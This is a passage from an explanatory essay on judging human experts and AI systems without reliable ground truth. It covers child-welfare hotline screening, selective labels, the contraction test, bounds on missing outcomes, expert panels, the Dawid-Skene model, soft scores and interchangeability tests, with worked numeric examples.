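With 11 people, the usual test for comparing two variances would have detected a change only if the standard deviation had fallen from 4 points to about 2 or less. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince acknowledge that this part of their study was the least able to detect an effect.

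A bigger difficulty is that screen-in rates, like the asylum judges' grant rates, capture only level noise, so a small gap between two rates can hide a lot of disagreement about individual cases. In Cheng and colleagues' figures for Black children, the tool's screen-in rate and the workers' were only 9 points apart. But just 48.6% of the children would have been screened in by both, so the two disagreed on about 35% of children, nearly four times the gap in rates. The tool could have made the screeners agree with one another much more often on individual cases, or less often, without changing the spread of their rates. The county would have to run a noise audit to find out.

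The 11 screeners were also unusual in having stayed in the job. Before the tool was introduced, they screened in 48.2% of children and their colleagues screened in 48.3%. Afterwards, the 11 screened in 52.7%, while everyone else, including many newcomers, screened in 36.1%. These figures are unadjusted, but they show a gap of almost 17 points between two groups that saw the same kind of score, and the consistency analysis covered only the 11.

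Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, examined this gap more closely in 28,736 calls from December 2016 to December 2019. They divided the 76 screeners into 11 seniors (who had worked both before and after the tool arrived), 16 juniors (who had started afterwards) and 49 temporary workers. Seniors screened in more calls than the other two groups at almost every score. The difference remained after adjusting for the type of allegation, the family, the month and the supervisor. Juniors followed the score more closely.

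The three groups saw calls with nearly the same average score (13.3 for seniors and 13.0 for the others), so the seniors weren't getting riskier calls by the tool's measure. But supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced people, and the score might not capture that complexity. Cheng and Chouldechova don't say which group made better decisions, because they had no good measure of maltreatment. The seniors may have noticed dangers that the score left out, or they may have kept habits from a time when the agency investigated more. Either way, a study that used the tool's score as its reference standard would rate the juniors above the seniors.

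Some evidence suggests that screeners had useful information of their own. Until February 2019, a fault made the tool give some calls the wrong score, usually one that was too low. The screeners didn't know this, but among calls with the same displayed score, they screened in more of those whose correct score was higher. Cheng and Chouldechova found no sign that senior screeners were better at this than junior ones.

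### The contraction test

In 2017, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction for comparing people with an algorithm when outcomes exist for only some cases. They had bail in mind, where nobody can learn whether a jailed defendant would have fled if released. Contraction starts with the most lenient judge, who released the most people and whose cases therefore have the most recorded outcomes. For a hotline, the equivalent is the screener who screens in the most calls.

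In an invented example, screeners A and B each receive 100 randomly assigned calls. A investigates 60 and B investigates 40. The researchers rank A's 60 investigated calls by the algorithm's score and drop the 20 lowest, leaving 40, the same number B investigated.

| | Investigations | Children found to be at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Screener A | 60 | 24 |
| Screener B | 40 | 18 |
| A's calls after dropping 20 at random | 40 | 16 on average |
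| A's calls after the algorithm drops 20 | 40 | 21 |

The algorithm's 40 investigations find 21 children at risk and B's find 18. Every call in the comparison has a recorded outcome, so the researchers don't have to guess what happened in calls without an investigation. (With so few calls, a difference of three could easily be chance, and a real test would need thousands.)

The test assumes that A and B receive comparable calls, since otherwise A's 60 could contain more children at risk, and that investigators find the same things whichever screener sent them. The result describes A and the algorithm working in sequence, because the algorithm only chose among calls A had already picked. It equals the algorithm's own performance only if the algorithm would have turned down the same 40 calls as A. If A dismissed them because of something the caller said, an algorithm working alone might have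 investigated some of them and wasted the visits. It might also have found children A missed.

In Allegheny County, the first assumption is doubtful because screeners work different shifts, and different kinds of call come in at night or at weekends. Contraction also needs level noise, meaning people who differ widely in how often they say yes, though such differences are a nuisance in nearly every other comparison. The 11 long-serving screeners had rates too similar to leave much room for dropping calls. The gap of almost 17 points between them and their colleagues would leave more room, provided researchers could show that the two groups' calls were comparable.

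### Bounds on the missing outcomes

Another approach is to work out the best and worst that the missing outcomes could be. Suppose a screener and an algorithm each investigate 50 of the same 100 calls, and that an investigation always reveals whether the child is at risk.

| Screener | Algorithm | Calls | Children at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigates | Investigates | 35 | 20 |
| Investigates | Screens out | 15 | 5 |
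| Screens out | Investigates | 15 | unknown |
| Screens out | Screens out | 35 | unknown |

The screener was right about the 25 investigated children who were at risk and about anywhere from none to all of the 50 screened-out calls, so the screener's accuracy is between 25% and 75%. The same calculation puts the algorithm's accuracy between 30% and 80%. These ranges overlap so much that they seem to rule out any conclusion.

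But the same missing outcomes count for both sides. Where the screener and the algorithm made the same choice, they are either both right or both wrong, so those calls can't affect the difference between them. Only the 30 calls on which they differ matter. On the 15 that only the screener investigated, the algorithm was right about 10 and the screener about 5. On the 15 that only the algorithm would have investigated, the algorithm is right about x children and the screener about 15 − x, where x is the unknown number at risk. Altogether,

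algorithm's lead = (10 − 5) + x − (15 − x) = 2x − 10

The algorithm's lead is between −10 and +20 points, a much narrower range than the −45 to +55 from comparing the two separate ranges. The algorithm is better if at least 6 of the 15 children were at risk.

*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) applies the same principle to choosing between several models when only some cases have labels. Bounding each model's error separately is valid but gives weaker results than bounding the difference between their errors. A model is certain to be best only if it has the lowest error whatever the missing labels are. The researcher can pay for more labels, and a child welfare agency could similarly investigate the 15 disputed calls. Investigating the 35 calls that both sides screened out would add nothing to the comparison. However, investigating the 15 would send social workers to families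 whom the agency's own screeners had decided not to investigate.

Without those visits, any firmer conclusion requires an assumption about the 15 children. The most convenient one is that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that a screener's decision gives no information about risk beyond what is in the records. In the example, the records show only what the algorithm would do. The screener investigated 35 of the calls that the algorithm would have investigated, and 20 of those children (57%) were at risk. If the same rate applied to the 15 disputed calls, x would be about 8.6 and the algorithm would lead by 7 points.

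However, a screener who listened to the call probably knew something that the records didn't contain. If the calls the screener turned down were no riskier than the similar ones the screener investigated, then 57% is the maximum and the lead is between −10 and +7. The +7 is the estimate most favourable to the algorithm and is based on the assumption that screeners know nothing extra, so a researcher who reports only that figure ignores the screener's main advantage.

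Liu, Molinari and Velez develop both approaches in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (draft, October 2026). They study the trade-off between accuracy and fairness across two groups, such as Black and white families. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group, and unfairness by the gap between the groups' rates of yes decisions. If outcomes are missing at random, and every kind of case has some chance of having a recorded outcome, the data determine a single best set of trade-offs. In the other approach, called partial identification, researchers assume nothing about why outcomes are missing, and the data usually allow a range of answers.

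The range can still settle some questions. Liu and colleagues give a test of whether an existing algorithm would be among the best available under at least one possible pattern of missing outcomes. If it would not, they construct one alternative that makes fewer mistakes in both groups without widening the gap between them, whatever the missing outcomes are. As in the small example, they have to assume the same missing outcomes for both algorithms, because different assumptions could by themselves make the existing algorithm look acceptable or unacceptable.

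Their method compares algorithms with each other. It would be harder to apply to a screener, because it assumes that decisions depend only on recorded information, and a screener also draws on the phone call. The simple bounds above don't need that assumption. They require only the screener's and the algorithm's decisions on the same calls.

### Inferring agreement from one decision per call

The agency's records contain one screener's decision for each call, so none of these methods can measure how often two screeners would agree. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues found a way to infer agreement for some calls.

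They first train a model to predict the screeners' decisions from the records. This avoids the selective-labels problem because the records contain a decision for every call. They then look for calls where the model assigns one decision a probability of at least 95%. If the model's probabilities are accurate, screeners made that decision in about 95% or more of these calls. If calls also reach screeners at random, nearly all screeners would decide these calls the same way.

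When calls don't reach screeners at random, a confident prediction may reflect one person's habit rather than agreement among screeners. For example, one person on the night shift might take nearly all the calls of a certain kind and always screen them in, and the model would then predict a screen-in with great confidence. To catch this, De-Arteaga's team calculates how much each prediction would change if one screener's decisions counted slightly more in the training data. They keep a call as an example of agreement if the influence is spread over many screeners who mostly push the prediction in the same direction, or if no single screener makes any real difference.

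The method can identify agreement among screeners but can't measure disagreement. When the model's prediction for a call is uncertain, the screeners may be divided, or they may all be responding to something the caller said that isn't in the data. The method therefore gives no overall kappa to compare with the Norwegian 0.50.

Where screeners seemed to agree, De-Arteaga and colleagues used the screeners' decision as the label, and elsewhere they used whether the county removed the child from the home. A model trained on these mixed labels was about as good at predicting removal as a model trained only on removals, and considerably better at finding families who received services or whose allegations the social worker believed. The researchers could check this only for investigated families, so the results don't directly show how the model performs on calls that screeners turned down.

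Treating agreement as correctness is a strong assumption, and the data cannot confirm it. The researchers tested what happens when it fails by simulating 20 experts who decided which emergency patients needed priority. A model trained only on recorded outcomes had an AUC of 0.795. The model that also learned from agreement had an AUC of 0.816 when half of the experts turned away every woman, because the method detected that the experts were divided. Its AUC was only 0.602 when all 20 turned away every woman, because the method treated their shared bias as expertise.

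The method may also be of little help with the calls that need it most, those that were never investigated. In the 2018 paper, which used Allegheny calls from the same years, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova could predict many screen-ins with high confidence but few screen-outs. So the screeners' agreement mostly concerned calls that already had an investigation, and it supplied few labels for the others.

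## Estimating the right answers when no one has them

When two experts give different answers to the same yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. If they differ on 20% of cases, their error rates must add up to at least 20%, so at least one of them is wrong on 10% of cases or more. The total can be higher, because they may also be wrong together on cases where they agree:

A's error rate + B's error rate = share of cases they decide differently + 2 × share of cases both get wrong

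Without an answer key, we can count the cases that two experts decide differently, but we can't tell the cases both get wrong from the cases both get right. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* that two experts who disagree can't both be perfect, while two who agree on everything could have any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

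Disagreement between judges can imply a high error rate. The two Miami judges granted 5% and 88% of Colombian claims. At those rates, they would decide at least 83 of the same 100 claims differently. If every claim has one right answer, at least one judge would be wrong about 42 or more.

Sometimes counting each grader's verdicts is enough to show that at least one of them is often wrong. In one of Corrada-Emmanuel's examples, two graders, OpenAI's GPT-4 and the creators of a benchmark called MT-Bench voting as a group, each looked at 25 pairs of chatbot answers from the benchmark and chose the better answer or declared a tie. The creators declared ten ties and GPT-4 declared three. Whatever the right answers were, at least one grader must have been right less than about 46% of the time on at least one of the three possible verdicts. Measured against human experts' judgments, GPT-4 did worse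 than that, recognising about 14% of the ties.

Bounds of this kind show that somebody is making mistakes, but to score an AI, researchers need an answer for each case.

### Votes, panels and adjudicators

The usual method is to ask several experts and take the majority answer. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) did something similar for an AI that names skin conditions, because the conditions included rashes, which doctors rarely biopsy. Three dermatologists from a pool of 14 judged each test case independently, and a voting procedure combined their ranked diagnoses. The combined diagnoses had a reproducibility of 0.73, compared with 0.62 between individual dermatologists.

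*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) measured how majority voting and discussion affect the reproducibility of labels. Six radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings, first alone and then in two panels of three, which discussed their disagreements on a website. Majority votes were more reproducible than individual readings for all six findings. Two rounds of discussion settled most disagreements and made the labels even more reproducible for some findings.

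A reproducible answer can still be wrong, since two panels can make the same mistake. As in the earlier example of three radiologists, a panel's vote is more accurate than its members' individual answers only if they are usually right and tend to make different mistakes. Panels are also expensive, and many studies do without them. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets for testing AI on eye images. Of these, 17% were labelled by one grader, 26% by two, and 25% by three or more. The number of graders was not specified for the rest.

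When two experts disagree, researchers often ask a senior colleague to decide. In the protocol for a study of fracture detection, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy*, two radiologists mark 500 X-rays independently, and a third, more senior radiologist decides the disputed cases. A consensus meeting follows only if significant discrepancies persist.

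This gives the third radiologist a lot of influence. Suppose the first two are each right 80% of the time and err independently. They will disagree on 32% of the images (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so the third will decide almost a third of the answer key. If the third has a strict threshold, an equally strict AI will score well on those images whether or not that threshold is right.

Discussion can give a senior colleague even more influence. If two junior members always defer to the senior one, the panel is only as accurate as that person, although the study will report a consensus of three. Recording each member's reading before the discussion, as Duggan and colleagues did, at least shows how often people changed their minds.

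Relying on the most confident expert can also make the estimate worse. *Utilizing a Digital Swarm Intelligence Platform to Improve Consensus Among Radiologists* compared ways of combining the answers of five radiology residents. Agreement with the reference diagnoses, measured by kappa, was 0.31 for their majority vote, 0.14 for the most confident resident's answer each time, and 0.39 when the five settled on an answer together through the software.

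Some studies use the AI's own output to help set the reference standard. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* tested an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. If the AI and the original radiology report agreed, the researchers accepted that answer. Two reviewers, who could see the report and the AI's output, judged only the remaining scans, and a third decided if the two reviewers differed.

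Suppose the AI and the report are each wrong on 10% of scans, including 4% on which both are wrong. They then differ on 12%. Even if the reviewers settle all of those correctly, each will appear to be wrong on only 6%, because nobody rechecks the 4%. The difference between their error rates is still correct, since the same 4% is missing from both. The method can therefore support a claim about which is better, provided the AI's output doesn't sway the reviewers, but it understates both error rates.

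### Checking against something outside the panel

A biopsy, a later scan or a more sensitive test can catch mistakes that a whole panel shares. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, used CT scans to check an AI that looks for seven findings on chest X-rays. They studied 940 patients from four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria who had had both kinds of scan. The two scans had to be no more than two days apart for findings that can change quickly, such as fluid around the lungs, and no more than 14 days apart for the others.

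CT shows many things that no one could see on an X-ray, so counting all of them would understate how well the AI reads X-rays. Radiologists at each hospital therefore compared both scans, and only the CT findings they judged visible on the X-ray counted as positive. By this standard, the AI caught 91% of fractures but only 64% of cases of atelectasis.

CT was supposed to remove human judgment, but the radiologists still decided what was visible on the X-ray. They decided by consensus, so Basar and colleagues could not calculate how often the radiologists would have disagreed. The rule also penalizes an AI that detects more than people do. If the AI correctly flags a small nodule that CT confirms but the radiologists consider invisible on the X-ray, the study counts a false alarm. A comparison with radiologists under this rule could therefore hide the superiority it was meant to find.

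The other drawback is that doctors order CT scans mainly for patients they are worried about. Across the hospitals in this study, the share of patients with consolidation or a similar opacity ranged from 4.7% to 27.8%, and the share of the AI's positive calls for it that were correct ranged from 7% to 72%. We can't learn much from either end of that range about patients who have an X-ray and then go home.

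Even a biopsy result depends on a pathologist's judgment. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases in three Spanish hospitals, in which agreement between pathologists averaged a kappa of about 0.5. A biopsy is still valuable because a pathologist looks at different evidence from a dermatologist and is less likely to make the same mistake.

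### Leaving out the doubtful cases

Researchers can also avoid the problem by dropping cases on which the experts can't agree. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* (Tudi, Abudoubari and colleagues, 2026) did this so that uncertain diagnoses would not distort its results. Three senior radiologists set the reference standard for 600 patients, with a kappa of 0.88. But a study that removes the scans its experts can't agree on will naturally find high agreement on the rest. Radiologists working alone had AUCs of 0.89 to 0.91 at the three hospitals, and the AI had 0.81. Those figures apply to patients whose scans were clear enough for a consensus, and a doctor doesn't know in advance whether a new patient's scan will be.

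Excluding cases on which experts disagree can remove most of the data. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) used language models to list the findings in each of the hospital reports for 13,735 chest X-rays, then used the lists to sample 1,000 X-rays. Three of 17 chest radiologists reviewed each sampled image and said whether they fully agreed with its list. At least two of the three fully agreed with the list for only 381 images. The team chose 200 of these, giving priority to rare findings and to images with several findings.

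The resulting test is still hard in some respects, but it leaves out every image on which most of its radiologists rejected any part of the list. Wei and colleagues note that difficult, disputed X-rays help expose a model's limits. They published how many radiologists agreed on each remaining image, so others can at least separate out the unanimous ones.

The effect on a comparison between AI and experts can be large. *Closing the AI generalization gap* (Rikhye et al., 2024) grouped skin cases by how much a panel of three dermatologists agreed. The table shows how often the top three suggestions included the reference diagnosis in one of the paper's two datasets.

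| Panel of three | AI | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 81.6% | 91.5% |
| Two agreed | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| None agreed | 63.0% | 61.6% |

The dermatologists would be ten points ahead of the AI in a study that kept only the unanimous cases, and tied with it in one that kept only the others. In the second dataset, the dermatologists led at every level of agreement, by 23 points on unanimous cases and 11 on the rest. Dropping doubtful cases makes the test easier for everyone, but it doesn't always favour the AI, since here the dermatologists gained more.

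### The Dawid-Skene model

A majority vote gives every expert the same weight, even if some are more careful than others. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates the right answers and the experts' reliability together, using only the experts' answers.

The model assumes that each case has one true answer, which nobody sees. Each expert has an error table, which gives the probability of every possible response for every possible true answer. For yes-or-no questions, two numbers determine the table, the expert's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. The share of cases whose true answer is yes is also unknown.

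The method has to estimate both the right answers and the experts' error tables, and either would be easy to estimate if the other were known. It starts with a guess at the answers, usually the majority vote, and fills in the error tables by counting how often each expert's answers match or differ from that guess. It then uses the tables to re-estimate the answers, giving more weight to reliable experts, and repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing. Statisticians call this expectation-maximisation.

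Here is one round by hand, with three raters and ten cases.

| Cases | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Majority | Probability of yes after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | 100% |
| 4 to 6 | yes | no | yes | yes | 100% |
| 7 to 9 | no | no | no | no | 0% |
| 10 | yes | no | no | no | 60% |

The majority says yes to six cases and no to four. Treating those answers as correct for the moment gives the error tables:

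| Rater | Says yes when the answer is yes | Says yes when the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| B | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| C | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 |

Now each case gets a new estimate. For case 10, multiply the share of yes cases by the probability that each rater would have responded as they did if the answer were yes. Then do the same for no:

yes: 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15

no: 0.4 × 0.25 × 1 × 1 = 0.10

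The probability that the answer is yes is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.10), or 60%. Two of the three raters said no, but both miss half of the yes cases, so their votes are only weak evidence against A's yes.

The next round recalculates the error tables with case 10 counted as 0.6 of a yes and 0.4 of a no. A's false-alarm rate falls to 12%, B and C look a little worse at spotting yes cases, and the probability for case 10 rises to 83%. A third round gives 93%, and further rounds bring it closer to 100%. By then the estimated answers are identical to A's, so A appears never to make a mistake.

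Ten cases can't justify that much confidence. A may be the best rater, or may say yes too easily. Practical versions of the method add a few imaginary responses to each error table so that no rate can reach 0% or 100%, but solving the problem takes more cases and more raters.

With enough data, the Dawid-Skene method can be considerably more accurate than majority voting. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulates twelve raters who missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, including two who were deliberately bad. With three raters per item, majority voting recovered 79.4% of the correct labels and Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1%. Giving more weight to accurate raters did no better than majority voting, because a single weight per rater doesn't account for a rater's yes being more reliable than their no.

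The votes alone don't determine which estimated answers should be yes and which should be no. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that swapping every yes and no in the estimated answers, and rewriting the error tables to match, fits the votes equally well. Researchers therefore have to assume that at least one particular rater is right more often than wrong. Starting from the majority vote makes a similar assumption about most raters.

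A later model called GLAD also allows some cases to be harder than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formula:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness))

A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on a case with an easiness of 1, and 55% of the time on a case with an easiness of 0.1. At an easiness of 0, every rater is guessing. This is more realistic than a fixed error table, but it still assumes that each case has one right answer.

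That assumption fits questions of opinion poorly. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene model to safety ratings in which more than a hundred people had judged many of the same items. The model treated people in the minority as incompetent and put most of the probability on "unsafe". If those people had good reasons for their view, the model's confident answer leaves out a reasonable position.

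### When experts share a mistake

The Dawid-Skene model also assumes that raters err independently once the true answer is fixed, so if a patient has pneumonia, one radiologist missing it doesn't make the next one more likely to miss it. Multiplying the probabilities for case 10 relied on this assumption.

Now suppose raters A and B learned from the same teacher and overlook the same subtle sign of disease, while C is always right. All three read 100 X-rays.

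| X-rays | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | True answer | Estimated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 20 | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 50 | no | no | no | no | no |

Starting from the majority vote, the method estimates that A and B are perfect and that C raises false alarms on 20 of 70 healthy patients. The next round changes nothing, so the calculation stops. In reality, A and B are right 80% of the time and C is always right. An AI that is always right would score 80% against these estimated answers, and one that makes the same mistakes as A would score 100%.

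More cases of the same kind would not help, and with three raters the problem can seldom be detected from the votes. Three raters can answer a yes-or-no question in eight combinations, and the frequencies of those combinations give seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns (two for each rater and the share of yes cases), so it can usually match the votes whether or not its assumption holds. With four raters there are 15 numbers and nine unknowns, so the model can be checked against the votes. If two raters agree far more often than the model predicts, they probably share either a mistake or a skill that the others lack, but it is still impossible to tell which from the votes.

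The estimated answer can be wrong even when each rater's accuracy is known. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three language models as raters, two of which share much of their training data. Even with the correct error rates for all three, a calculation that assumes independence picks the wrong answer because it counts the two similar models as separate pieces of evidence. This risk is acute for researchers who use several AI systems on a panel.

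There is evidence that human experts share mistakes too. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* reports how dermatologists labelled skin photographs that several neural networks had misclassified. Cohen's kappa for their labels was only 0.08 on those photographs, compared with 0.61 on a control set. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among the dermatologists, fell less, from 0.46 to 0.28. If the Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the recorded diagnoses, as it appears to, the dermatologists agreed with one another more than with the right answers. The two statistics aren't strictly comparable, and the researchers chose these photographs because they were hard, so shared mistakes are probably less common in ordinary cases.

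Checking some of a rater's answers against an outside test can partly correct for the rater's errors. Suppose biopsies on some patients show that a doctor has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If the doctor then diagnoses 31% of a new group as sick, the true share of sick patients is (0.31 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 30%. According to *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, this correction doesn't require raters to err independently, because it uses one rater at a time. It does require the doctor's error rates to be the same in both groups, and it doesn't identify which patients are sick.

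Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, tested how much such assumptions matter for NuCLS, a collection of breast-cancer images whose creators had inferred labels with a method like Dawid and Skene's. Without using those labels, Olayinka estimated how often an AI would agree with an additional pathologist. The estimate ranged from 0.41 to 0.65 depending on the assumptions, some of which let the AI and the pathologists err together. The difference in estimated agreement between pathologists' answers collected with and without an algorithm's suggestions stayed close to zero in most of the analyses. As with the embolism scans, a difference is often more reliable than the two estimates being compared, because the same distortion affects both.

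### Scores that keep the uncertainty

All of these methods can produce a single answer for each case, but researchers can also keep a 60% probability of "yes" as a probabilistic label instead of rounding it up. An AI then gets 0.6 of a point for saying yes and 0.4 for saying no.

Lionetti and colleagues adapt the area under the ROC curve (AUC) in this way. An image that three of five experts call positive counts as 0.6 of a positive and 0.4 of a negative. For example, three images might have yes-vote shares of 100%, 60% and 0%. One AI ranks them in that order, from most to least suspicious, and another swaps the first two. Under a majority vote, the 100% and 60% images both count as positive, so both AIs have a perfect AUC of 1. The soft version gives 0.89 to the first AI and 0.71 to the second. Even a perfect ranking scores below 1 when the experts disagree.

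They compared ordinary and soft scores for four neural networks on nine tasks with skin photographs and chest X-rays. The soft scores were lower and closer together, and on several tasks a different network came first. VGG-16, an old and simple design, led on three findings in one X-ray collection. In one of the pneumothorax tasks, ordinary and soft AUC had a squared correlation of only 0.47. With four networks, a change in one network's rank can produce a figure that low, so the results are better evidence that rankings change than of how much they change. When the team repeatedly resampled the experts' answers, soft scores also gave more consistent rankings than ordinary scores.

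A soft score treats the share of votes as the probability that the answer is yes, which is a guess when there are only three or five votes. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) also accounts for uncertainty in that probability. It uses a large set of skin cases for which dermatologists had ranked possible diagnoses from 419 conditions.

In one case, five of six dermatologists listed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and four listed haemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels. Two put haemangioma alone in first place and one put melanoma there. Stutz and colleagues used a statistical model to generate many sets of probabilities compatible with the six lists, and counted how often the most probable condition was among an AI's top three. An AI that left out melanoma was right in 70% of the sets, while one that included both conditions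 was right in all of them. Both would have been correct if the answer key had listed only haemangioma.

The top diagnosis was significantly uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. An AI's accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points depending on which compatible set of probabilities was used as the answer key, so a lead of two or three points over a dermatologist on such data could come from the choice of key alone. The usual single key also tended to overstate accuracy. When Stutz and colleagues required the AI's leading diagnoses to match the experts' leading diagnoses as a set, scores fell sharply and the ranking of the four AIs changed.

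The size of these effects depends on a setting called reliability, which is how much the researchers trust the dermatologists. Nobody knows the right value, so the team reported results for a range of values. If they trust the dermatologists completely, the method gives the ordinary score. A second statistical model gave the first AI in the example 52% instead of 70%. The method also can't separate disagreement caused by ambiguous photographs from disagreement caused by unclear instructions.

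*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) combines the Dawid-Skene model with partial credit. It estimates an error table for each human rater and the probability that each AI response is incorrect, partly correct or correct, worth 0, 0.5 and 1 point respectively. An AI's score is its average expected credit. The paper tests stability by removing some raters at random and checking whether the ranking changes. If one rater's vote decides a majority, removing that rater can flip the result, while expected credit usually shifts only a little.

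They tested the method on four existing collections of human ratings and compared the rankings with those from majority voting.

| Collection | What people rated | AI systems | Raters | Ratings | Cases where all raters agreed | Systems that changed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Chatbot answers | 6 | 65 | 6,710 | 16.6% | 0 |
| ConvAbuse | Abuse in conversations with chatbots | 2 | 8 | 9,571 | 78.4% | 0 |
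| QAGS | Factual accuracy of summaries | 2 | 169 | 2,859 | 65.6% | 0 |
| MSLR | Summaries of medical evidence | 6 | 2 | 78 | 69.2% | 5 |

The order changed in only one collection, which had just four to eight responses per system, and two raters provide very little information about who is reliable. The new rankings were also less stable than the majority-vote rankings when raters were removed, so the changes are more likely to be noise than a correction.

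On MT-Bench, where people disagreed most, the change of method kept the systems in the same order but changed the gaps between them. GPT-4's lead over Vicuna-13B, a small open model, shrank from 31 points to 22. When the team removed raters, the ranking was also somewhat more stable than under majority voting.

In simulations, where the right answers are known, Bonagiri and colleagues found that rounding the Dawid-Skene answers gave more accurate scores than keeping partial credit. With only three ratings per response, partial credit was slightly less accurate than majority voting. All three methods put the systems in the right order about 99% of the time in most settings. The researchers acknowledge that their method, like Dawid and Skene's, assumes that raters err independently.

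These studies rank AI systems against one another. Adding human experts to the ranking brings back the problem of scoring panel members against answers that their own votes helped determine, so researchers have to re-estimate the answers for each expert without that expert's votes. They should also leave the AI's answers out of the estimate, because including them would bias it in the AI's favor.

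## Testing whether an AI could stand in for one of the experts

Researchers can also compare an AI with experts without deciding which answers are right. They measure how well the experts agree with one another and how well the AI agrees with the experts. If the AI agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with one another, it could replace one of them without making the group's answers less consistent. The CheXNet result was of this kind, although Stanford announced it as a finding about accuracy.

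The comparison is fair only if the people and the AI work under the same conditions. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, recommend a matched baseline for testing AI judges, models that grade the output of other AI systems. Several clinicians apply the same criteria to the same cases without seeing the AI's verdict or each other's, and the researchers decide beforehand how to resolve disagreements. Blinding matters because an AI's answer can sway the people who see it. In a mammography study the paper cites, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

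Researchers also need to use the same statistic to measure how well the experts agree with each other and how well the AI agrees with them. *Phase-adaptive automated whole-liver quantification of signal intensity-derived liver indices* uses intraclass correlations for both, in a test of software that takes five measurements of the liver from MRI scans. In 50 patients, the correlations were 0.960 to 0.989 between two radiologists and 0.936 to 0.977 between the software and a radiologist. On four of the five measurements, the software agreed with both radiologists slightly less well than they agreed with each other.

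*NewsBench* reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 among experts judging whether a news source was state-controlled. The AI judge had an F1 of 0.95 against labels that a senior expert had settled wherever the others disagreed. Alpha measures how well the experts agreed with each other, and F1 measures how well the AI matched the final labels, so comparing them doesn't show that the AI applied the rule more consistently than the experts did.

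### The interchangeability test

Radiology researchers use the interchangeability test to find out whether a new kind of scan could replace an established one. According to *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy*, which compares a simplified set of scans with the standard set, the test is particularly useful when no reference standard is available.

To test an AI, researchers ask several people to judge every case and calculate how often two of them agree, averaged over all pairs. Then they replace one member of each pair with the AI and calculate the agreement again. The loss of agreement is the individual equivalence index:

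equivalence index = human-human agreement − AI-human agreement

The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the index. The AI passes if the upper end of that interval is below a margin the researchers chose in advance.

Suppose that three experts (A, B and C) and an AI answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions.

| Experts' answers | Cases | AI gives the majority answer | AI gives the other answer |
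|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 76 | 67 | 9 |
| A disagrees with B and C | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| B disagrees with A and C | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| C disagrees with A and B | 12 | 9 | 3 |

A and B agree on 88 cases, A and C on 84, and B and C on 80, an average of 84%. The AI agrees with A on 83 cases, with B on 81 and with C on 79, an average of 81%. The index is therefore 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −3.5 to 9.5. The AI would pass with a margin of 10 points and fail with a margin of 5. The interval treats the three experts as fixed, so a pass would apply only to them.

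Some researchers instead test how replacing one human reader with the AI changes agreement across the whole panel. *SIFTING* (2026) tested a language-model system that works out the stage of a lung tumour from written reports. The researchers made this comparison in each of 5,000 random samples of the reports and allowed agreement to fall by only 0.5%.

When an AI replaces one expert on a panel, the panel's average agreement falls by less than agreement in the affected pairs, because some pairs still consist of two humans. In the example, replacing one expert at random lowers the average from 84% to 82%, a loss of 2 points instead of 3. With k people on the panel, the loss is 2/k of the equivalence index. The margin for a large panel should therefore be smaller than the margin for a small one.

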